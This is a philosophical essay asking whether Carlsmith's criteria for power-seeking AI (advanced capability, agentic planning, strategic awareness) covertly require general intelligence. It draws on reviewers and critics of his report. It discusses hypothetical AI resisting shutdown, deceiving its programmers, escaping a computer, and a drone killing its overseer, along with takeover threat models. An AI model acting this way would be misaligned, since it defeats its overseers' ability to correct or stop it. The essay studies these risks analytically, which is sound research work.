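# Do agency and awareness criteria for AI risk bring general intelligence back in?

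## The three criteria and the general intelligence they were meant to replace

An AI system might take control of the world away from the people who built it. Much of the writing about this risk assumes that such a system would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what human minds can do. Some philosophers and AI researchers have tried to argue that AI poses this risk without making that assumption. Their three criteria for a dangerous system are great skill at some tasks that bring power, an ability to plan, and an understanding of how people gain and keep power. They leave open whether the system is generally intelligent.

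Requiring a system to understand power may bring general intelligence back under another name. To know what power would do for it, a system has to know something about people, institutions, computers and money, and how they affect one another. A system that knows all this may already be what most people mean by a general intelligence, in which case the three criteria mostly reword the argument. If it isn't, a machine could be dangerous while still being poor at most of what humans do, and it would be a mistake to wait for AGI before worrying.

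### Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) set out the list in detail. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, to examine what he saw as the core argument that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He calls behaviour misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it comes from a fault in the system's objectives. A trading program would be misaligned if it diverted money to serve a different objective, but only incompetent if it lost money by misjudging a stock.

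His argument has six premises about the world by 2070, and each supposes that the ones before it are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith calls these APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. He counts it as an incentive even if people only want the work done and an APS system happens to be the cheapest way to do it.
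3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so and yet look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
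6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and spent most of his pages on the middle four. He therefore argued only briefly for the premise that defines the three conditions, although every later premise is about systems that meet them. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the argument but treats these six claims as a leading formulation of it.

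Thorstad targets instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals would find the same means useful, including power. This idea connects the premises about building such systems to the premises about their seeking power. Whether a machine's goal is to cure a disease or to win at chess, it will do better with more computing power and will fail if somebody switches it off. Carlsmith's list of such means, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, includes staying in existence, keeping one's objectives unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. He also gives a small example in which OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world. The agents learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, though their rewards depended only on seeing or staying out of sight.

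Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis joins two claims: that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks that none of the leading defences establishes this. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney uses a formal model and reaches a more mixed verdict. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, since one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing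 what the agent wants. He adds that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Carlsmith presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that holds by default, with possible exceptions. He imagines an APS system that runs an electrical grid and wrongly favours one town over another, but never considers seizing power. Training might produce such a system, but its planning would have to consistently leave out a fact available from its own model of the world. Carlsmith suspects that this is hard to arrange.

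Whoever is right about how agents would respond to the usefulness of power, agents can plan around it only if they recognize it. A chess program might win more often if it could bribe its opponents, but it models only the board, so it can't plan to bribe them. This is why Carlsmith's list includes planning and strategic awareness, which he says he chose to pick out the kind of goal-directed thinking to which arguments about the value of power apply. Given that purpose, one can ask how much understanding the awareness condition needs to require.

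### What the three conditions require

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world to whoever does them very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can meet the condition if they more or less fully automate the task. He does not say how many tasks the set must contain. He admits the standard is imprecise, partly because the skills that bring power change with society and technology.

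Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, using models of the world. The central example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The person uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and chooses actions whose outcomes score well by certain criteria. A machine qualifies if it comes close enough to this that observers can predict its behaviour as they would the person's.

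Carlsmith does not require an agentic planner to maximise expected utility, have long-term goals, modify itself or go on learning while in use. It can even be a system that only answers questions. The criterion is therefore easy to meet. MuZero, which learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan moves, counts as an agentic planner. AlphaGo, which uses planning to choose its moves in Go, also counts, as do various self-driving cars, as far as Carlsmith knew. Thermostats and forest fires do not count. A text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count either, unless it writes the plan to promote some objective of its own.

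Strategic awareness is the most important condition here, and Carlsmith words it in two ways. In the first premise, the models behind a system's plans must give a reasonably accurate picture of the "causal upshot" of getting and keeping power over people and the world around them. Section 2.1.3 of the report explains the condition and says those models must be "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to do this.

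The short wording specifies only what a model has to get right. The longer one describes the sort of model that could get it right, beginning with the word "broad", which a reader who sees only the premise could easily miss. The word "enough" limits this requirement, because Carlsmith asks only for as much breadth as the task of representing power takes. Whether that amounts to wide knowledge depends on how much of the world a planner has to model before it can tell what power would do, which he does not settle.

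He does offer a test. A strategically aware planner has models that would let it answer, "about as well as humans can", questions about what would happen if it gained more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off. It must also use those same models when it plans. A chatbot that discusses its own shutdown fluently passes only if it also uses that knowledge to choose what to do.

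The question about being turned off demands more than the one about computing power. An answer about computing power could cover only the system's own operation, such as a deeper search or a faster result. An answer about being turned off has to account for other people, since the outcome depends on who notices, whom they tell and what they try next. The comparison with humans is also loose, because Carlsmith does not say which humans set the standard. Most people could give only a vague account of what would happen if a program in a data centre resisted shutdown, while a security engineer could give a precise one.

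Carlsmith's verdicts on actual systems do not help much with this, because the systems are easy cases. AlphaGo fails, since its models do not extend beyond the Go board. Self-driving cars probably fail too. He had not looked into them, but he understood them to combine something like a route planner, which has a limited model of the world, with short-term predictions of what other road users would do. He gives no separate verdict on MuZero's awareness, but the objection to AlphaGo applies to it as well, since its models are also models of games. A verdict on an intermediate case would be more useful, such as a system that knows computer networks thoroughly and human politics hardly at all. Carlsmith grants that strategic awareness comes in degrees, but he does not mark any point on the scale.

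### Why Carlsmith avoided the term AGI

In Carlsmith's view, advanced capability does not require "human-level AI", superintelligence or AGI. Part of his reason is that the terms are muddled. People use "human-level AI" for a system that is in some general way as intelligent as a human, for a system that can do anything a given human can do (without settling whether that human is average or the best), and for a state of technology in which unaided machines do roughly every task better and more cheaply than workers. "AGI" is even more muddled, since people use it to mean human-level AI, a human-like ability to learn, a method of building systems or, he writes, just "you know, the big AI thing".

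He objects more sharply to the habit of contrasting AGI with "narrow AI", which he thinks confuses how readily a system learns new tasks with how well it performs the ones it already has. A bright school-leaver, for example, could learn surgery, accounting or Portuguese but doesn't yet know any of them. A program might do fifty jobs that engineers trained into it one at a time, yet be unable to learn another. Calling either of them general is confusing unless we say in which respect.

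Carlsmith says he also wrote "advanced capabilities" instead of "AGI" or "superintelligence" partly because a system with narrow skills could be dangerous. A system highly skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely even if it could do little else, and one skilled at science could design a new virus. An APS system need not outperform humans even in every strategically important domain, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. This lower bar includes some systems that would not be very threatening. Carlsmith accepts this because he was looking for conditions necessary for risk more than sufficient for it, and he doubts that any single capability threshold is both. In a footnote he concedes that the wider picture behind his report, in which humans build agents much more intelligent than themselves,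 perhaps requires a fuller automation of human thinking than his capability condition implies.

All these remarks concern capability. Carlsmith sets AGI aside in his definition of advanced capability, but he does not do the same for strategic awareness, the condition whose definition includes the word "broad". He comes closest in an aside about specialised systems, where he writes that designers might make an APS system's competence as narrow as possible, though the system would still "by hypothesis" be an agentic planner with strategic awareness. He evidently thinks that a machine can combine narrow skill with a wide understanding of power, but he does not argue for it there.

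### Where the idea of strategic awareness came from

Carlsmith refers readers to a "closely related" concept from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. It appears in *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry on Arbital, a website that collected explanations of AI alignment ideas. An agent with this awareness understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that the programmers around it are agents it can model, and that it is part of a complicated real world that can be relevant to its goals. Once it knows that it will stop acting when the computer shuts down, it can look for ways to prevent the shutdown. Once it also models the programmers as having beliefs, it can look for ways to keep them from forming a belief that would lead them to shut it down. Yudkowsky wanted designers to solve the problem of safe shutdown before any system reached that point.

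Much of this is what researchers now call situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances. Carlsmith shifted the emphasis from those circumstances to power. Both include knowing about the off switch, but a system could know that it is an AI on a server and still have little idea what it would gain by controlling a bank or a ministry.

Yudkowsky names three possible ways for an agent to acquire the awareness:

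- its programmers teach it the relevant facts explicitly;
- it is general enough to learn the facts, and the domains they belong to, without anyone having programmed them in;
- it is so good at the specialised task of improving itself that it becomes general enough to learn them.

Only explicit teaching gets there without generality. The self-improving system starts out specialised, but it has to become general on the way.

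How much the teaching route helps a defender of the three criteria depends on what a system must already be able to do before it is taught. Yudkowsky's list of facts is short, but in the same entry he judged that the algorithms of the time were nowhere near able to reason usefully about the big picture, "even if we deliberately tried to explain the domain". A system can easily store the sentence "I run on hardware that people can switch off", but to use it in a plan, the system must connect it with whatever else it knows about hardware, people and its own goals.

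Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a companion entry, deals with that further step. It sets a two-part threshold at which an AI might resist its off switch, consisting of strategic awareness and "cross-domain consequentialism", the ability to reason backwards from a goal through steps that belong to different fields. For example, to escape from a computer by making its memory chips imitate a mobile phone signal, an AI would have to relate its memory accesses to phone signals, phones to the internet, and the internet both to the computing power it wants and to the people who will try to stop it if they notice. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and design a better dam with honeycomb in it. According to the entry, planning across fields in this way "probably requires generality". It describes general intelligence as the "most obvious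 route" to many of the dangerous abilities it lists, which leaves open the possibility of less obvious routes.

The same entry also contains a point in the defenders' favour. An AI might get a very rough grasp of the big picture (programmers have power over me, my goals depend on my survival) before it could model phones or internet security. That could be enough to motivate it to resist shutdown, even though it would be hopeless at doing so. So a planner may begin to find power attractive at one level of understanding but only be able to get it at a higher level, where the case for bringing in general intelligence is stronger.

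Today's language models pick up facts about off switches and server rooms from their training text, though nobody sets out to teach them these facts. Neither teaching nor general learning ability quite describes this process. As Carlsmith noted in 2021, training a system on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what it learns about its strategic situation.

### Three senses of general intelligence

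Whether a broad enough model of power amounts to general intelligence depends on what "general intelligence" means, and people who use the term disagree about that. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions. By others, today's systems still lack essential faculties. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both declared that AGI was here. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. The term can mean at least three different things.

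One sense of general intelligence is breadth of knowledge, meaning that the system has usable knowledge of most domains, at any level of skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, holds a similar view. He argues that predicting the next word of a text takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of requests. On his account, early language models were general although barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman ability.

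Another is breadth of learning ability, the capacity to learn new domains. Arbital defines AGI this way, by comparison with the much wider range of things that humans can learn and chimpanzees cannot. Joscha Bach, an early promoter of the idea of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and that it would have read far less than a person and learned much better. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests something like this by putting a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, so that it has to work out the goal itself. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

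The most demanding sense is breadth of expert performance. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as summarised in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. GPT-6 Astra's results are uneven by this standard. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on a test of realistic office workflows and 59.3% on one of complex professional tasks. A system can therefore score near the maximum on a test of learning and still be far from doing most jobs better than people.

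Some definitions mix the senses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures it with tests adapted from the ones psychologists give to people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that AI systems from 2024 and 2025 are "jagged" on this measure, with high proficiency where knowledge counts and critical deficits elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. Those systems had broad knowledge but lacked part of what a person uses to learn.

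Writers also disagree about whether general intelligence includes agency. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that current AI is generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Chen and colleagues weigh three tiers of evidence, from adequate conversation through expert problem-solving to revolutionary discovery, and Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that they think frontier models already meet the first two. They answer the objection that these models do not form their own goals by arguing that the Oracle of Delphi would still count as intelligent if it answered every question correctly but only when asked. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thought this reply too hasty. He wrote that it is at least plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations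 and pursuing them adaptively. If Chen and colleagues are right, a machine could be generally intelligent and know everything about power, yet not be an APS system because it makes no plans. If Conner's suggestion is right, general intelligence is closer to what makes something an APS system, although Carlsmith's planners may take their goals from a user.

Of the three senses, strategic awareness is closest to breadth of knowledge. Carlsmith's condition concerns what a planner's model of the world contains and how accurate it is. He does not require the planner to keep learning once it is in use, and he requires better-than-human performance only at the tasks that bring power. The charge that his criteria implicitly require AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, therefore depends heavily on the word "broad". The charge is easier to defend if AGI means a wide, usable knowledge of how the human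 world works, or if, as Yudkowsky's routes suggest, a machine is unlikely to acquire that knowledge without first being a general learner.

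## The case that strategic awareness amounts to general intelligence

Someone who thinks that Carlsmith's criteria let general intelligence back in can argue for it in five steps.

1. To disempower humanity, an AI system has to make plans that foresee how people, institutions and technology would respond to it, and how its own operators would.
2. A model of the world that foresees all this about as well as humans can takes in most of the domains that humans know about.
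3. A system that plans well with such a model is competent in most of those domains.
4. A system that is competent in most domains is generally intelligent.
5. So a system that meets the three criteria, and is aware enough to disempower humanity, is generally intelligent.

Suppose a system has a goal that it can pursue only while it is running, so it starts renting extra servers as a backup. An engineer may notice the bill and tell a manager. The manager may call the hosting company or a lawyer, and if a newspaper gets the story, a minister may take an interest. To foresee this, the system has to know something about accounts, offices, contracts, journalism and government, and a plan to take power from everybody would require it to know much more. So its model plausibly covers most domains, provided we mean breadth of knowledge. That knowledge can be fairly thin, since the system has to know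 what a lawyer could do to it, but not most of what a lawyer knows.

The argument is most likely to go wrong in its use of the word "competent". An ambassador may be very good at predicting how ministries, banks and newspapers would respond to a coup, yet unable to write a program or set a broken leg. If competence in a domain means being able to reason sensibly about it, the ambassador is competent in most domains, and so is a system that plans with a similar model. But if it means doing the work as well as people who do it for a living, the ambassador is competent in only one or two, and being good at predicting responses would not make a machine competent in many more. An argument that moves from the ambassador's kind of knowledge to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it switches from the first meaning to the second.

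Breadth of learning ability matters because people's responses change. People who discover that a machine is working against them change their passwords, procedures and eventually laws, so a planner's accurate model of them may become misleading within days. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks which specific forms of awareness and planning a system would need to develop a world model as good as the US military's and keep it up to date. Keeping it up to date requires learning, which Carlsmith's criteria leave out but a long contest with humanity might well demand.

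The argument also starts from what a system needs to succeed, but a system can be aware of how power would help it without having a workable plan to get it. The five steps apply only to systems that are aware enough to succeed, though a critic can fairly answer that those are the systems people worry about.

### Why awareness might be hard to keep narrow

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. The longer wording of his awareness condition refers to "different forms of power" over humans and the world. Money, computing power, votes, secrets and soldiers are all such forms, and each is useful for its own reasons. A planner that understood only computing power would have a model of just one. A system could perhaps leave out several forms and still meet the condition, but the plural makes it hard to read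 the condition as requiring only one.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report, gave a more practical reason in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. As he summarised Carlsmith's case, planning is often most useful when the planner's simulation of the world reflects many aspects of it, including how people form beliefs and what kills them. Designers may want some of this, since a medical or military system, for instance, should be able to predict that an action would kill someone. But they may not be able to control finely what else the simulation represents. It could be quite hard to build a sophisticated autonomous weapon that can predict the most relevant effects of its actions but not that killing its overseer would stop the overseer from shutting it down. Carlsmith replied that the summary was basically in line with what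 he meant.

If that is right, knowledge that designers give a system for one purpose will tend to serve others. Garfinkel thought this especially likely if planning emerges in training without being designed. He was less confident that the threatening kinds of awareness are unavoidable if engineers build the planning process deliberately, although he still expected avoiding them to be very difficult. The weapon example is persuasive for closely related knowledge, since a machine that knows what bullets do to enemy soldiers is close to knowing what they do to its overseer. It is much less clear that the same machine would end up knowing how parliaments or stock markets work.

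### The chess program that leaves the board

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made a similar point about an older argument for AI risk. That argument combines two claims. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a goal that someone has given the machine. If the word has two meanings, the argument's conclusion does not follow.

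In section 3.2, Müller and Cannon try to rescue the argument by using instrumental intelligence throughout, and ask how a chess program could then become dangerous. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero are already superhuman and pose no existential risk. A chess program knows nothing beyond its digital board, not even what the pieces look like. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that improves itself until it realises that computing power, electricity and its own survival would all help it win. It might then study its opponents' psychology, or conclude that the safest course is to kill everyone. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer becomes a threat because it can step out of the "frame" of chess and consider the wider picture. They regard moving between frames as an important feature of general intelligence.

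They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order while staying alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. They think people who use instrumental intelligence to argue that AI poses an existential risk widen the concept until it seems to become general intelligence. Carlsmith's verdict on AlphaGo suggests he would agree about the chess program.

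However, the main distinction Müller and Cannon draw concerns reflection on goals, and breadth matters to them mostly as a step towards it. They ask why an AI that can realise what is relevant to winning wouldn't also realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant. Any line between the thoughts it can and can't have seems arbitrary to them. Their example is an imaginary machine called "AlphaGo+++". On the view they criticise, it can think that it will lose if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but it cannot think that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

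A critic of Carlsmith can use the first half of this but has to be careful with the second. A machine that plans the bank robbery must know what banks keep, why a Go player might take a bribe and what the police do about robbers. It is hard to see how it could learn all that and remain ignorant of elections or hospitals, so a limit on its knowledge would look arbitrary here too. But most of the thoughts that are closed to AlphaGo+++ are judgements about what is good or right, and a planner could know as much about the world as anyone without accepting them. Carlsmith's criteria do not require a system to reconsider its final goals. If general intelligence includes the ability to do so, as Müller and Cannon believe, a system could have all the awareness he requires without being generally intelligent.

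Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, denies that the line is arbitrary. A thought may be "accessible" to a machine in the weak sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the strong sense that the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player can consider anything a human can. But greater intelligence may make some conclusions harder for it to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because part of being intelligent is not believing what is false. To a machine whose sole goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" just means winning fewer games, so it is right to reject as false the claim that killing all humans has negative utility when the number of wins stays the same. Häggström says the same of the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

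He also explains why such a machine would seldom change its goal after thinking about it. A machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to preserving ecosystems will judge the change by its current goal, and in most situations switching would mean fewer paperclips. But he cannot dismiss the possibility that there are objective moral truths which any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn, and which compel whoever learns them to act on them. He doubts that all of this holds and calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order", though he admits that if it did hold, most of his reasoning about stable goals would fail.

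With that reservation, Häggström has a good answer to the charge that a wide-ranging intelligence would question its goals. But his answer doesn't help someone who wants to leave general intelligence out. His Go player can consider any thought that humans can because he assumes from the start that it is superintelligent, with all the meaningful cognitive capabilities that humans have. He defends the older argument by granting that the machine can be fully general and denying that this would improve its goals, whereas Carlsmith was trying to assume less about the machine's abilities.

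Häggström's view that all intelligence is instrumental gives some support to the critic's step from knowledge to competence. If the same reasoning can serve any goal, a planner that knows enough about hospitals to exploit them could turn to reducing their waiting times. It would already know how doctors, patients and managers tend to respond to new rules. On this view, a system with a broad model and a good planner would be tolerably competent in whatever the model covers. I would expect exceptions, since a brilliant campaign manager can run a shop badly, and a machine might have practised planning for only one sort of goal. Still, the argument makes it harder to insist that wide knowledge and wide competence are unrelated.

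### What Carlsmith's reviewers asked

Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report had trouble with his definitions. Thorstad, the critic of instrumental convergence, wanted more clarity about the required scope of strategic awareness, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, about what strategic awareness is. An anonymous reviewer was hesitant about the definition of APS systems as a whole. None of these comments amounts to an accusation that the criteria covertly require AGI, but that accusation depends on the required scope of strategic awareness, which "broad enough" doesn't specify.

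In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel called the concept of an APS system a large improvement on "AGI", though he worried that many separate AI models working together might need different treatment from a single one. He found the three-part definition inelegant and proposed merging advanced capability with strategic awareness. An APS system would then be one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users.

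Although this would remove the word "broad", "long-lasting" would still require some breadth. A machine would need only one reliable way to seize power, but it would also have to predict that the power would last. Its users would have months or years to work out what had happened, find allies and try to undo it, and a machine that could not foresee this would have no good reason to expect to keep that power. How much breadth it would need depends on how thoroughly its first move disables everyone who might respond.

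Carlsmith kept his own version for two reasons. First, he had used "advanced" to tie capability to today's world, so that a system could still count as an APS system in a future where everyone had improved their defences and it couldn't get much power. Under the merged definition, that system would stop counting once the defences worked, because it could no longer truthfully predict success. Second, he thought the merged definition would let in oracle-like systems, which can generate plans but don't use their planning in pursuit of objectives, and he wanted to exclude them. Neither reason settles how much of the world a system has to understand. He did like Garfinkel's phrasing that developers may need to create systems that can figure out how to seize power but choose not to.

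In another exchange, more directly about generality, Garfinkel described a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands, and sometimes considers going to the gym but stays in. His point was that talk of "objectives" makes us imagine agents as more single-minded than they need to be. Carlsmith agreed that the couch potato is a strategically aware agentic planner. He saw the difficult question as whether one can build a planner that is just as unthreatening but significantly outperforms humans at tasks such as science, engineering, hacking and persuasion.

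The couch potato is generally intelligent by most people's standards, and lacks only great skill at something that brings power to qualify as an APS system. This supports the critic's case, because if an ordinary adult's understanding is the standard for awareness, an APS system needs a comparable understanding, at least of power, plus a superhuman ability. A defender can answer that humans come to understand power as part of a general upbringing, and that a machine may come to understand it some other way. Ordinary people meet the awareness criterion, but we don't know how much of their knowledge they need to meet it.

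### Whether generality comes back quietly

Carlsmith's text gives little support to the possible further charge that he lets generality back in quietly, behind a definition that seems to avoid it. The word "broad" appears in the main text of his report. When a critic quoted another passage as his definition of the AI he was concerned with, Carlsmith corrected the mistake in an online comment, listed the three criteria and referred readers to section 2.1 for the details. His comment used the short wording, but section 2.1 gives the longer one.

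Carlsmith also acknowledges a gap between his criteria and the larger worry behind them. The report begins with a "backdrop" picture, in which intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force and humans who build agents much more intelligent than themselves are playing with fire. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. These are already fairly general abilities. People often support the picture by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans. He finds this suggestive but far from airtight, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees.

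In footnote 14, Carlsmith adds that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and companies, rather than unaided individuals, so it is unclear how much of human dominance comes from intelligence and how much from culture, technology and trade. He thinks a full version of the backdrop picture needs more detail on this, and concedes that the picture may require fuller automation than his criteria imply. This concession concerns capability, so it doesn't show that strategic awareness requires generality. But it suggests how generality could affect readers who never notice it in the definitions. Someone who finds the six premises convincing while imagining the backdrop's agents, which surpass us at every kind of learning and reasoning, may be crediting a narrower APS system with some of those agents' abilities.

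Two other parts of Carlsmith's report could easily lead a reader to equate APS systems with AGI. In a footnote on the imprecision of his capability standard, he says that his preferred precise threshold would be the automation of roughly every task that human workers do. He immediately adds that the threats don't require this. A large collection of specialised machines could also reach that threshold without any one of them being general. And when he estimates how soon APS systems will be feasible, he lists as evidence only forecasts of other things, including transformative AI, human-machine parity and the first publicly known AGI, perhaps because nobody had forecast APS systems as such.

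A writer at Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, simplified Carlsmith's model by assuming that the system performs all important tasks at a superhuman level, and conceded that this assumption was not innocuous. The writer also assumed that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy could model power accurately, so superintelligence implies strategic awareness. That seems right, but the critic needs the converse, that strategic awareness implies general intelligence. This doesn't follow, just as knowing anatomy doesn't make someone a surgeon. Some people expect general systems to arrive before narrow ones that understand this much about power, but that forecast doesn't change what the criteria mean.

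So "quietly" is unfair to Carlsmith. But his disclaimers about AGI concern only capability, and a reader could reasonably think they cover awareness too.

### Whether "general" means enough for the charge to matter

A sceptic might reply that the dispute is empty because nobody knows what general intelligence is. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) finds definitions of AGI "all over the map", including human-level intelligence, cognition that exceeds ours in all areas, the optimisation of economically relevant forms of cognition, and a novel form of transhuman life. The sceptic could add that agency and awareness criteria can hardly bring AGI back in if it is an illusion. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, subtitled *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance".

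But even though "general intelligence" has several meanings, we can test the charge against each one. Carlsmith's criteria plainly do not require a machine to exceed humans in all areas or to be a new form of life, so the charge is false on those definitions. On the definition that mentions economically relevant cognition, whether the charge holds depends on how much of the economy the machine has to master. The charge is most plausible if the term means "human-level intelligence", in the sense of the understanding that an ordinary adult has.

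Some of the disagreement about AGI has no bearing on the charge. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputes the commentary in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues. He thinks we have to squint to see general intelligence in current language models, and he traces the claim that they have it to functionalism, a theory of mind that judges a machine by what it does and has influenced thinking about AI since Alan Turing. Someone who rejects functionalism may refuse to call any such machine intelligent, whatever it can do. Carlsmith does not need to take a side, because his standard for planning and awareness is whether we can predict what a system will do, and a critic can apply the same kind of standard to general intelligence.

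The complaint that "general" is vague also raises a problem for Carlsmith's defenders. If nobody can tell whether a system is general, nobody can show that the criteria don't require generality, and "broad" is no better defined than "general."

A critic might do best to drop the word and discuss particular domains. A planner could presumably answer Carlsmith's question about being turned off as well as we can without knowing any music theory or dentistry, but it would almost certainly need some grasp of computers and of how people act when they are frightened. It is less clear whether it would need law, medicine and the history of revolutions, which may matter more for keeping control of a country than for keeping a server running. Nobody has yet listed the domains required, and whether they amount to "most domains" depends partly on how finely we divide them.

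## The case that a few strong abilities plus planning are enough

A defender of Carlsmith's criteria can accept that a dangerous planner must know a little about most things, but deny that this makes it good at most things. A forger who can copy any signature may know no more than other adults about banks, police and courts. She can still steal from a bank if she has a plan that combines her skill with that ordinary knowledge. She would be harmless if she only copied signatures for a museum, and a neighbour who knows as much about banks but can't forge is no threat to them either.

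A machine could resemble the forger. It might be superhuman at breaking into computers, have a layman's understanding of nearly everything else, and be able to plan. Its knowledge would be broad but shallow, it would not perform at an expert level across many domains, and it might or might not be able to learn new ones. On this view, Carlsmith's criteria bring back general intelligence only in its least demanding sense. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* takes a similar view of the near future, predicting that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Recent AI performance makes such a mixture easy to imagine. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) recounts that AI has excelled at olympiad mathematics, while leading chatbots told a man to walk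 to the garage that was going to repair his car.

Planning matters because it lets a system do things it has never practised. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel imagined a Bond villain who had to learn to take over the world through repeated attempts, the way people learn to ride a bicycle. Somebody would notice the failures and stop him. A system that tests its plans in an internal simulation can fail there instead, and its developers may not notice if they can't read the simulation. Garfinkel thinks a system with enough experience could learn any behaviour without planning. However, it would get few chances to practise seizing power.

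Another reason Carlsmith gives for singling out planners is that a planner that wants to keep its power would work against the people trying to take it away. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't act to stop the cleanup.

### What an autonomous weapon has to know

Garfinkel's autonomous weapon is a good test of how much knowledge a planner needs, because it can hardly be kept from predicting that a dead overseer won't switch it off. Suppose an armed drone patrols a front line, and an officer at a control station can shut it down. To fight well, the drone has to predict that its shots will kill people, that dead people stop shooting and giving orders, and that a unit without a radio stops receiving orders. It also has to track where its own side's people are to avoid hitting them.

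The designers want the drone to know all of this. If it also knows that the officer's signal would end its mission, it knows enough to predict that killing the officer would prevent the signal. The designers could try to leave the officer out of its model of the world, but then it could not try to avoid hitting the officer.

The drone can predict what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, as Carlsmith's question requires, at least for one human and the next few minutes. To do this, it doesn't need information about why the war began, who pays for it or how a parliament might end it, or the ability to treat a wound, write a contract or hold a conversation.

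A drone could kill its overseer without knowing that another officer may take over the controls, that the air force may shoot it down, or that it will need people to refuel it. Any soldier would know these things. Without that knowledge, the drone would probably be destroyed by the evening.

A planner can also predict what killing would achieve and still rate it so badly that it never kills. Garfinkel, who is more optimistic than Carlsmith, thinks training might often produce this result. He describes a system whose trainers penalise anything close to violence and any use of doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The training building has only one such door, so the system learns to avoid that door but not fire exits in general. In a new building it sometimes walks through fire exits, against its designers' wishes, but it doesn't hurt anyone.

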